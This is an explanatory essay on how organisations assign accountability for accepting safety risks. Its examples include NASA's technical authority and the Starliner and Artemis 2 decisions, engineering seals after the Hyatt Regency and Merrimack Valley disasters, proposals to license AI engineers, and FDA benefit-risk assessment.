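The FAA still faces similar disputes. In 2023 bird strikes twice triggered a device in the 737 MAX's engines that limits vibration, and smoke from leaking oil entered the cabin on one flight and the cockpit on the other. One FAA team wanted a temporary change to take-off procedures. The review board refused, partly because another team thought the change would increase pilots' workload and create new dangers. That is a legitimate reason, but accident investigators at the FAA warned that the risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgement, according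 to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

In an April 2026 audit, the inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but had not addressed all of the investigators' concerns. Officials at a pilots' association said some pilots might not know about the device's effects. The FAA agreed to the audit's recommendations, which included telling pilots about the risk and checking their training. Nobody had reported another such incident by January 2026. Airlines expect to have the software fix across the fleet by mid-2028, but the number of aircraft that need it grows as Boeing delivers more, and any delay would prolong the risk.

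## The named decision-maker, independent agreement and dissent

After the second 737 MAX crash, a congressional committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the forecast of further accidents. The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running. NASA tries to avoid such gaps by making one named manager accountable for each risk acceptance. Its risk management directive, NPR 8000.4C, also requires independent experts to agree with the decision or send it to someone more senior.

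### One signer and three agreements

At NASA, the manager of the unit that runs the risk, such as a project manager, decides whether to accept it. Boards can discuss the decision and advise, but they cannot make it. Each unit agrees with the level above it on criteria for which risks its manager may accept. The manager can ask others to do the analysis but remains accountable for the result.

The technical authority must then concur on three points: that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept this risk, and that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a project manager wants to fly with a valve that sometimes sticks. The technical authority might find that engineers tested the valve at the wrong temperature, so the case is unsound. If the tests are good but the risk exceeds the project's criteria, a more senior manager has to decide. Even if the case is sound and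 the manager is entitled to sign, the technical authority may think the risk is unacceptable because a better valve will be ready in a month.

A technical authority who refuses on any of these points must send the decision up one level, to senior management. If the technical authority agrees, the manager still has to report the acceptance to senior management, which does not have to make a decision.

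NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, allows a manager to go ahead "at risk" even after a refusal, while more senior officials consider the disagreement, as long as those officials know beforehand. This is reasonable for work that people can undo, such as building a part they may later have to replace. It makes much less sense for a launch, but the slides call only for NASA to settle the dispute first whenever possible. In an extreme case, NASA's head of safety can suspend the work.

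The slides give other members of a project's board three choices: to agree, to disagree but fully support the decision, or to ask for a recorded dissenting opinion, which goes to higher management. An organisation could not function if every disagreement went to higher management, so it needs the second choice. But people who take it may leave no record of their doubts, so a file without a dissenting opinion does not show that everyone agreed.

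### Independence from schedule and budget

Before the Columbia accident, the managers responsible for the Shuttle's cost and schedule also controlled its technical requirements and waivers. The programme also paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The Columbia board thought this arrangement made it too easy for schedule pressure to weaken safety decisions. It wanted an independent technical authority that was funded directly by headquarters and had no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would control requirements and waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that the Shuttle was ready to launch.

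NASA adopted part of this design. It now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, each with power delegated by the head of the agency. They are funded from outside the project, and engineers paid by the project can advise its manager but cannot hold this authority. The slides cite two decisions to justify the change, the launch of Challenger in cold weather and the refusal to get images of Columbia's wing.

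But the project manager still accepts the risk and remains responsible for the mission's safety. The manager understands the whole mission, which is a good reason to leave the decision with them, but they are also under pressure to launch. The 2007 rules blurred the separation further by allowing one engineer to be both a project's technical authority and its systems engineering manager, with the project manager's agreement. In that case, another engineer had to approve some of the waivers, because people at NASA are not supposed to grade their own work.

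The current directive also departs from the board's recommendation that the technical authority have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under the directive, a technical authority who agrees that a risk is acceptable also agrees that the decision properly balances safety and mission success against cost and schedule. This makes some sense, because nobody who considered only safety would ever approve a crewed launch. The technical authority also judges the technical case separately and can refuse on technical grounds, however expensive the delay. Still, asking the same expert to weigh the schedule brings back some of the pressure that the board wanted to remove.

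In its 2025 annual report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, named technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA.

### Duty holders and authorizing officials

In British military aviation, the commanders who operate the aircraft make the decision. The Ministry of Defence adopted this system after the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in 2006. A "duty holder" is an officer personally answerable for risk to life in a particular area of flying. Typically, the commander of an air station reports to a more senior duty holder responsible for many aircraft, who reports to the head of the service. Each must keep the risk both tolerable and ALARP. A duty holder who cannot do so, perhaps because a repair costs more than the budget allows, must stop the flying or refer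 the problem upwards.

In US defence, procurement officials accept a system's risks. A British duty holder commands the people who face the danger and can ground the aircraft the same day, but relies on a separate procurement organisation for much of the engineering information and many of the repairs. Personal responsibility can also lead to prosecution. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, prosecutors can charge individuals who work for the Ministry of Defence, though not the ministry itself, because it is part of the Crown.

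US government agencies have a similar post for computer systems, and it is the closest existing counterpart for a software release. Before an agency runs a system, a senior official called the authorizing official must accept its security risk in writing. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this official receives a plan of the system's protections, an assessor's report on how well they work, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can authorise the system, attach conditions or refuse. A representative can prepare the decision but cannot sign it. The authorisation either expires on a set date or continues while the agency monitors the system, and a significant change to the software can require a new decision.

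At NASA, the chief information officer approves the appointment of every authorizing official. If a system's weakness could affect a mission, the official has to coordinate with the mission's manager. NASA's directive also addresses deliberate attacks, which are a rarer concern with mechanical parts. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails, but they have little basis for estimating how often someone will attack. NASA therefore recommends estimating how likely an attack would be to succeed if someone attempted it, which leaves the signer without an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

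| | NASA missions | UK military aviation | US government computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | The manager of the project or programme | The commander responsible for the flying | A senior official of the agency |
| Who checks independently | A technical authority, who must agree or send the decision up | A regulator outside the chain of command | An assessor, who reports weaknesses but cannot block the decision |
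| Limit on what the signer may accept | The criteria agreed with the level above | The risk must be tolerable and ALARP | The official's own judgement of what is acceptable |

The authorizing official has the most freedom of the three, because no outside expert has to agree. NIST also lets several officials authorize a shared system jointly, which NASA's rule of one accountable person would not allow.

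### Starliner

Boeing designed the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA buys flights on it as a service, so Boeing judged many of its risks first. Under the directive, when NASA accepts a supplier's system, it takes over responsibility for any remaining risks, including those the supplier had already accepted. A NASA technical authority must also evaluate the technical case independently.

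Thrusters failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the investigation report that NASA published in February 2026. The investigators found that NASA had accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and in doing so had mischaracterised how severe it was.

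Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of them and docked. The investigators praised the decision to dock, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have been more dangerous.

Managers and engineers then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. Boeing said publicly that it was confident they could. On 24 August Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced that Starliner would return empty, and it landed in September. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. If that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after a mission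 planned for eight to 14 days had lasted about nine months.

In the dispute over Starliner's return, people did not know who would decide. Management meetings had no published agenda, so staff went to all of them in case one settled the crew's return. Some felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". In a blog post, the management scholar Michael Roberto (2026) highlights the investigators' finding that leaders at NASA and Boeing had communicated a "posture of risk acceptance", which divided the team.

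The safety panel blamed part of the confusion on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call" after the docking. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for too long, said Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel formally recommended changing the rules on declaring mishaps. Yet the panel's previous annual report had commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. Investigators had not yet published what they learned from 66 interviews about how the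 meetings went.

NASA now classifies the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, put the cost at about 100 times the $2 million threshold, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The investigators identified three root causes. NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract, so it knew too little about the capsule. Boeing's engineering let the thrusters operate outside their approved range. NASA also accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to fly astronauts.

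The hands-off approach matters most for the directive, because a signature adds little if neither the signer nor the technical authority has the data to judge the supplier's case. NASA's announcement of the findings attributes acceptance of the thruster risk to the agency as a whole and does not name the official who accepted it. Isaacman said leadership had failed at several levels, up to the administrator. That may well be true, but the directive requires a single person to be accountable for the decision to fly.

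The root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown in February 2026, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). Isaacman has ruled out another crewed flight until NASA understands and corrects the technical causes. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported in June that even the next uncrewed flight could be up to a year away.

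### Artemis 2

The decision to fly Artemis 2 with its existing heat shield was more open and rested on far more analysis. NASA formally made it in December 2024, after the independent review of the damage to Artemis 1. Managers had also considered keeping the crew in Earth orbit, sending another empty capsule around the Moon, or using the Artemis 3 capsule, whose shield would let gas escape. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that they rejected swapping capsules because the two differed too much. For example, the Artemis 3 capsule had docking equipment that engineers could not fit to the Artemis 2 capsule.

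In one respect the Artemis 2 shield was worse than the Artemis 1 shield, which had shed material. Gas could pass through about 6 per cent of the Artemis 1 shield's surface, and those areas did not crack, but the Artemis 2 shield had none. NASA had made this change before Artemis 1 flew so that engineers could test the shield's bonds more easily, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

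NASA relied mainly on a steeper descent, which shortened the main period of heating from 14 minutes to eight. Engineers also tested what would happen if they were wrong and large pieces of the shield came off. They heated the structure underneath for up to ten minutes and concluded that the capsule would stay intact and the crew would survive. This test was valuable because it did not depend on their explanation of the cracks being right. The NASA inspector general's audit, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), also lists unexpected melting of bolts between parts of the spacecraft and 24 power disturbances during Artemis 1.

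Charles Camarda, the former astronaut who had dissented publicly, objected that NASA's computer model could predict when cracks would start but not how they would grow. Scientific American reported that he also wanted NASA to try the new descent without a crew first. *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft* (Wattles, 2026) quotes Dan Rasky, a former NASA heat shield expert, who compared the situation to standing "at the edge of the cliff on a foggy day". Even Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation and thought the crew would be safe, called the risk moderate rather than low.

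In January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and another critic, the former astronaut Danny Olivas, to question the engineers for more than three hours. Olivas had said weeks earlier that he would be reluctant to fly on the capsule, but he changed his mind. He accepted that the model could not predict how cracks would grow, but was reassured because its results matched laboratory tests and the damage on Artemis 1. Camarda was not persuaded. Isaacman had said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, so the critics got a hearing, but the decision was not really open. As outsiders, they also had no right to appeal to a higher level under the formal dissent process.

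The final flight readiness review took place in March, three weeks after NASA published the Starliner findings. The agency's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, asked for concerns or disagreements, according to KWBU (2026). The officials sat quietly for a while to give people time to speak, nobody objected, and the vote to proceed was unanimous. Inviting dissent was better than discouraging it, but silence in a room of senior managers is weak evidence of agreement. Written opinions collected before the meeting would have been stronger evidence.

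Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that managers declined to estimate the chance of losing the crew. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said he was not sure what such numbers meant in reality. NASA had put the chance of losing the capsule on Artemis 1 at 1 in 125. The rocket had flown only once before, so a precise figure would have been misleading, but with a range the public would have known roughly how much risk NASA was accepting.

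Isaacman, Kshatriya and Honeycutt all defended the flight in public, but neither Berger nor Wattles, in the report on the March review, names the person who signed the acceptance of the heat shield risk. The public could therefore learn the reasons for the decision and which officials supported it, but not who served as the single accountable individual the directive requires.

### Judging the decisions by their results

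Artemis 2 launched on 1 April and landed safely on 10 April. In October NASA counted nine places where the heat shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis 1, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA (2026) said its analysis confirmed that the shield had performed as expected.

A good outcome does not prove that a decision was good, and a bad outcome does not prove that it was bad. Suppose that before the flight an observer thought it equally likely that the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. A safe return is 99 per cent likely in one case and 90 per cent likely in the other. After a safe return, the observer should put the chance that the lower figure was right at

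0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52 per cent,

which is hardly more than before. If the crew had died, the same calculation would have put the chance that the higher figure was right at about 91 per cent. A disaster therefore says more about the size of the risk than a success does, though it would not by itself show that the signer had been careless.

The condition of the shield is better evidence than the crew's survival, because engineers had predicted that the new descent would reduce the damage, and it did.

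Nobody was hurt on Starliner, but NASA concluded that its decisions had been poor. Isaacman said the path the agency took "did not reflect NASA at our best", according to Aerospace America. The empty capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived in it. Leaving them on the station was still reasonable, because NASA could not predict how the thrusters would behave and had a safer way to bring them home.

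### For and against a single signer

A single signer makes it clear where a decision will happen. Starliner's engineers would not have needed to attend every meeting if they had known who would decide on the crew's return and when. Personal accountability should also encourage care, because someone who must defend a decision alone has a reason to read the test results and ask awkward questions, while each member of a committee can assume that another member has done so.

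Holding one named person responsible can be unfair, because the last person to sign may have had little influence over the choices that created the danger. NASA changed the design of Orion's heat shield in 2015 and had fitted the Artemis 2 shield before Artemis 1 flew. By December 2024 every option was expensive, risky or both. If the crew had died, blaming the signer alone would have been scapegoating and would have drawn attention away from the earlier decisions. An acceptance record can make such scapegoating less likely by stating which choices the signer inherited and who made them.

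Critics also worry that personal accountability makes officials too cautious. A signer may be blamed for an accident, while a delay harms many people who never learn of it. This is a real concern for useful systems, but Starliner's managers faced the opposite pressure. Witnesses told investigators that these managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Whether a signer is too cautious or too bold probably depends on what the organisation rewards, so changing the signature rule alone may not correct either fault.

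The most serious objection to relying on a single decision-maker is that one person can be wrong. Suppose a manager and a technical authority each overlook a dangerous flaw in 20 per cent of the cases where one exists. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in only 4 per cent of those cases. But requiring both to agree also blocks more sound proposals. If each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of them, and these errors are also independent, at least one will object to 19 per cent. Sending disagreements to a higher level is a sensible compromise, because an objection then leads to another review without automatically blocking the proposal.

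The benefit of a second person's agreement shrinks quickly if both people rely on the same information. If a misleading briefing causes both to miss the flaw in 10 per cent of cases, and each still misses 20 per cent overall, they will miss it together in about 11 per cent of cases, nearly three times the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Paying a technical authority separately from the project does not prevent this kind of error. The authority also needs access to the original data and enough money to commission tests the project has not chosen.

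## The engineer's licence and seal

NASA's technical authorities get their power to object from NASA, whereas professional engineers in the United States get their licences from a state government. An employer can therefore dismiss an engineer but cannot take the licence away. A licensed engineer must approve projects such as bridges, dams and the structure of large buildings, and does so by putting a personal seal on the drawings.

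### What the seal certifies

Licensing rules vary between states but are broadly alike, according to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). An applicant needs an accredited four-year engineering degree and four years of increasingly responsible work under a licensed engineer, and must pass one exam on engineering fundamentals and another on professional practice. Licensed engineers must follow a code of ethics that puts public safety, health and welfare first, and may only take on work they are competent to do.

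An engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", meaning that they controlled the engineering decisions, either by making them or by supervising the people who did. The rule is meant to stop engineers from selling a signature at the end of a project they had no part in. In Missouri in the 1980s, it was a crime for engineers to seal plans they had neither prepared nor closely supervised.

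The seal certifies that the work meets a professional standard, which is different from accepting a risk. Suppose a warehouse owner wants a storage platform that can carry only 80 per cent of the load the building code requires, and offers to accept the risk in writing. The engineer still cannot properly seal the drawings, because the platform does not meet the code. If the owner pays for a platform that does, the engineer can seal the drawings, but some risk remains, for instance from a rare earthquake. The seal does not authorise the engineer to accept that risk for the owner, who still decides whether to build and use the platform.

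The seal gives an engineer grounds to refuse. On the night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and one manager signed the recommendation to launch. If the law had required an engineer's seal, a manager without a licence could not have supplied it. An employer can look for a more compliant engineer, but that engineer would also risk losing a licence. This risk deters engineers only if licensing boards punish those who approve work they have not checked.

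### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year.

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, screwed onto the rods beneath its beams. Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, had trouble with this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

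Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each of its connections to the rods. In the original design, the lower walkway hangs directly from the same rods as the upper one, so each connection on the upper walkway carries P. After the change, the lower walkway hangs from the upper one, so each of those connections carries 2P. Each rod attached to the roof carries 2P in both designs, which may be why the change looked harmless.

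Even before the change, the connection had only about 60 per cent of the strength the city's building code required, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). The change doubled the load on the connection, which reduced the figure to about 30 per cent. The investigators estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell. A connection that met the code could have carried more than three times the load that evening, and even the original design would have held.

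Judge Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the engineers came to approve the change. Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who ran the project under Gillum, expected Havens to design the connections. But the drawings looked as though G.C.E. had already designed the connections, and Havens relied on that. Duncan approved the new rods without the necessary calculations and assured the architect that they were safe. When a G.C.E. technician asked about the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

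Havens then sent G.C.E. its shop drawings, the detailed plans for making the steelwork. These carried stamps showing that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had reviewed them, but not Gillum's seal. G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of connections like those shown in the drawings, but nobody did one.

The engineers had another chance to find the fault when the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

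Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld this in 1988. Gillum had argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the steel company, and that he could not be responsible for shop drawings made later by people he had no authority over. The court held that custom could not override the law. Under Missouri's rules, an engineer who sealed any of a project's plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. The court called this duty "non-delegable", meaning that Gillum remained responsible for work he gave to others. He was therefore responsible for Duncan's failures as well as for his own failures, such as sealing a drawing without making sure that anyone had reviewed it.

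Gillum had a point about authority, because engineers can't easily answer for the work of people they cannot instruct. But G.C.E. had contracted to provide all the structural engineering, and it could have rejected the shop drawings. If custom could shift the duty, each company could have blamed the other. Missouri still lets engineers disclaim responsibility, under seal, for other people's documents, according to LegalFix's *Section 327.411*.

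The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had already failed in their duty when the hotel was built with their approval. This principle is sound, since a dangerous design can stand for years by luck. But the board brought its case only after 114 people had died. The seal identified who was responsible for the design but did not ensure that anyone checked the connection.

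### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never need a seal. Under a rule called the industrial exemption, many states let companies do engineering work without a licensed engineer in charge. In *Emergency Response*, an article in the magazine of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), Boykin (2019) cites an NSPE task force's finding that unlicensed engineers do the overwhelming majority of engineering.

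New York's exemptions from licensing appear in *An Act to amend the public service law and the education law* (New York State Senate, 2021), a bill to narrow them. One covers a manufacturer's employees when they work on its own products. Another covers utility employees if a regulator supervises the safety of the lines and equipment they work on. These exemptions have some logic, because a regulator can inspect a gas network directly and a manufacturer can be sued over a faulty product. However, no individual engineer has to answer for the design. Missouri also did not require a steel company's staff to have licences, and in the Hyatt case the court saw this as a reason to hold the licensed engineers responsible.

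### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts. Leonel Rondon, who was 18, died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Twenty-two people were taken to hospital.

The local utility, Columbia Gas, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Devices called regulators let gas from high-pressure pipes into the low-pressure network that supplied homes. They measured the pressure in that network through small pipes called sensing lines, and opened wider when it fell. The sensing lines were still attached to the old main when workers disconnected it. As the pressure in the old main dropped, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. Columbia Gas had fitted two regulators in a row so that one could back up the other, but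 both measured the pressure in the same main.

The engineer who prepared the plans did not yet have enough experience to take the professional exam, and had not looked at drawings that showed the sensing lines. Two licensed engineers signed off on the project, but the NTSB found that neither was in responsible charge of it. Massachusetts did not require an engineer to seal the plans, because it exempted utilities. A construction manager who had emailed colleagues about the need to move the sensing lines signed three reviews without objecting that the plans omitted this step. The department that maintained the pressure regulators did not take part in the reviews.

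In November 2018 the NTSB, which also investigates pipeline accidents, urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for utilities. On 31 December the governor signed a law requiring a licensed engineer's seal on plans for gas work that could seriously endanger the public. In September 2019 the NTSB made a similar recommendation to the other states with exemptions. It first counted 31 such states, then corrected the number to 34.

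It is less clear that a seal would have prevented the accident. The NTSB named weak engineering management as the probable cause, and two licensed engineers had already missed the problem. The NTSB concluded that a formal study of how the system could fail would have revealed the danger, but said only that a seal would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans. Still, a law requiring a seal would have put one engineer in control of the whole design and given that engineer a strong reason to ask where the sensing lines were.

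Other states moved more slowly than Massachusetts. Virginia's licensing board drafted a change to the law, while officials in Illinois and Maine were still considering how to respond, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020). New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2019, but the State Assembly's matching bill, *An Act to amend the education law and the public service law* (2019), died in committee. A senator introduced another version in 2021.

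The American Public Gas Association agreed that people with the right knowledge should review plans, but objected to making a licence the only accepted proof of that knowledge (APGA, 2019). An unlicensed specialist may indeed understand gas pressure regulators better than a licensed engineer who has mostly designed bridges. But the specialist has no licence to lose, and so has less protection against an employer who wants the work approved quickly.

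Federal regulators have moved towards the industry's position. A committee amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) would have required a licensed engineer to approve every gas distribution project before construction. It would also have given that engineer access to all relevant records, which might have revealed the sensing lines. PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, later published a looser proposal, *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023). It would allow either a licensed engineer or another expert to certify plans for significant changes to pressure control, according to EnergyWorldNet's *The Distribution Rule Advances* (2026). The proposal also called for a qualified person to monitor the pressure during risky work, but PHMSA was considering whether to drop that person's explicit authority to stop the work. An advisory committee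 backed the main proposals in May 2026, and the rule was still not final in June.

### Licensing software and AI engineers

Software engineers had their own licensing exam for only six years. NSPE developed it with the Texas licensing board and two bodies representing computing and electrical engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards had written in support. But only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, which began in 2013, and 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES, the national council that runs the licensing exams, withdrew it after April 2019.

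The numbers were probably low because few employers needed the licence. A structural engineer must have one to seal building plans, but a programmer could usually build and sell software without it. The low numbers therefore do not show that software engineering is impossible to examine.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes making a licence compulsory for engineers who build commercial AI products. The profession would discipline its members and set technical and ethical standards for each field. Sharma argues that AI engineers currently serve profit-seeking companies, that governments lack the speed and expertise to solve the problem alone, and that lawsuits against technology companies have rarely succeeded. A licence would give engineers some power over design decisions that their employers now control. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to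 certification*, expects that as AI takes over the work of junior programmers, training will become more like that of professions that already require licences.

A serious obstacle is that AI engineering has no settled standard of practice. After the Hyatt collapse, investigators could compare the walkways with a building code and calculate how much load the connections should have carried. Nobody can calculate what a large AI model will do in the same way, and experts disagree about which tests would show that it is safe enough. Auditing has a similar problem. Illinois passed an AI safety law requiring audits of developers, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the required auditors as a profession that does not exist.

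Sharma proposes that the profession write the standards. That would take time, and an early standard could give official approval to methods that do not work. A narrower licence could start with duties that are already clear. Duncan, for example, told the architect that the new rods were safe without having done the calculations. A licensing board could similarly punish an AI engineer who reported a safety test that nobody had run, even if experts disagreed about how much the test would have shown. Such a licence would make test reports more trustworthy, but it could not certify that a model was safe.

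Some politicians would give permits to companies instead. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would require AI laboratories to get government permission for advanced work. Employees who broke the rules could be banned from the industry for ten years, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. These penalties would give employees a reason to refuse illegal work. A seal requirement would also let an engineer hold up a project that had all its permits but did not meet the profession's standards.

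## Benefit and risk in drug and device approval

An engineer who seals a building plan certifies that the building meets a code. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, because every drug has side effects. Under FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when used as the label describes.

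Medicine therefore has no fixed upper limit on risk like the one British regulators set for workers. Suppose a cancer drug kills 1 in 200 patients within a year, five times the yearly risk of death that HSE regards as unacceptable for a worker. If the drug also saves 20 in 200 patients from dying of cancer, FDA could reasonably approve it. It would reject the same drug as a treatment for hay fever. The patient who takes the risk may also be cured by the drug, whereas a worker gets no medical benefit from breathing dangerous dust.

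### The framework, row by row

FDA staff record their assessment in a table. In each row, they separate the evidence and its uncertainties from their conclusions. *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024) includes a version of this table for Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this inherited disease lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. They usually need a wheelchair by adolescence and die at around 30.

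| Row | What FDA staff consider | The reviewers' view of Elevidys |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | How serious it is, and which of its effects matter most to patients | Muscles waste away, and the disease is eventually fatal |
| Current treatments | How well they work, and which patients they fail | Steroids delay the decline but have many side effects; two newer drugs have improved matters, but patients still need better ones |
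| Benefit | How large and certain the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether patients would notice it | The main trial did not show a benefit on the measure chosen in advance |
| Risk and its management | How severe, likely and reversible the harms are, and whether warnings or monitoring would reduce them | Liver injury in 40 per cent of patients, some cases of heart or muscle inflammation, no deaths; monitoring after approval would be enough |
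| Conclusion | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients | They do not, because no confirmed benefit offsets the risks |

The first two rows affect how much risk and uncertainty FDA will tolerate in the others. The agency tolerates more when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, and less for a preventive drug that healthy people will take. The framework has no formula for combining the rows, so two experts can agree on almost every entry and still disagree about the conclusion.

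FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across all the intended patients, whereas a doctor and patient weigh them for one person. If a drug helps a few people greatly but harms many, and nobody can tell in advance who will benefit, FDA may refuse to approve it even though some patients would accept the risk. It may approve the drug if doctors can identify the people most likely to benefit. FDA also considers some harms to people other than the patient, such as those from misuse of opioid painkillers or accidental exposure to them.

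### The separate standard for devices

The law sets a different test for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and surgical implants. A drug maker needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which normally means well-controlled trials, while a device maker must give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Evidence for a device must be scientifically valid but can include well-documented case histories as well as trials. The probable benefits to health must outweigh the probable risks, and the device must produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the intended patients.

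Many moderate-risk devices take a shorter route, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA may then never weigh the new device's benefits and risks from scratch.

### Measuring patients' tolerance of risk

Regulators can ask patients how much risk they would accept. RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* describes a survey of 540 adults with obesity, done for a study of weight-loss devices. In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents chose repeatedly between imaginary devices that differed in features such as the weight lost, how long the loss lasted, the side effects and the risk of death. The researchers also checked that answers changed sensibly with the size of the risk, according to *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions*.

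In a common version of the method, each device gets a score, and the chance that someone prefers device A to device B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The researchers look for the score that best predicts people's actual choices. With invented numbers, it might be

score = 0.1 × percentage of body weight lost − 0.4 × deaths per 10,000 patients − 0.6.

The final 0.6 represents the burden of the operation and its side effects. Having no device scores zero. A device that removes 10 per cent of body weight scores 0.4 before accounting for the risk of death. Each death per 10,000 patients subtracts 0.4, so the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 in 10,000. For a 14 per cent weight loss, it is 2 in 10,000.

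The same formula gives the smallest benefit that would justify a known risk. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* estimates that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death in return for losing about 10 per cent of body weight for five years. In the invented example, someone who disliked the risk of death four times as much would want to lose 22 per cent. An average would not describe either person, so the researchers reported how preferences varied. The FDA can then approve a device for people who would accept its risks, as long as the label shows others why they might refuse it.

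In 2015 FDA approved an implant that blocks nerve signals between the stomach and the brain, although the device had missed its main target for weight loss. The agency cited a survey of patient preferences as part of its reasoning, but RTI notes that nobody can tell how much the survey influenced the decision. By 2020 patient preference evidence had figured in only five completed device decisions. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* attributes this partly to uncertainty about how to design the studies. Survey respondents also face no consequences if they choose badly, and their answers cannot show how dangerous a device is.

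### Eteplirsen

FDA reviewers write separate assessments of a drug, and a named official signs the decision. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, overruled the reviewers of eteplirsen, a drug meant to help about 13 per cent of patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

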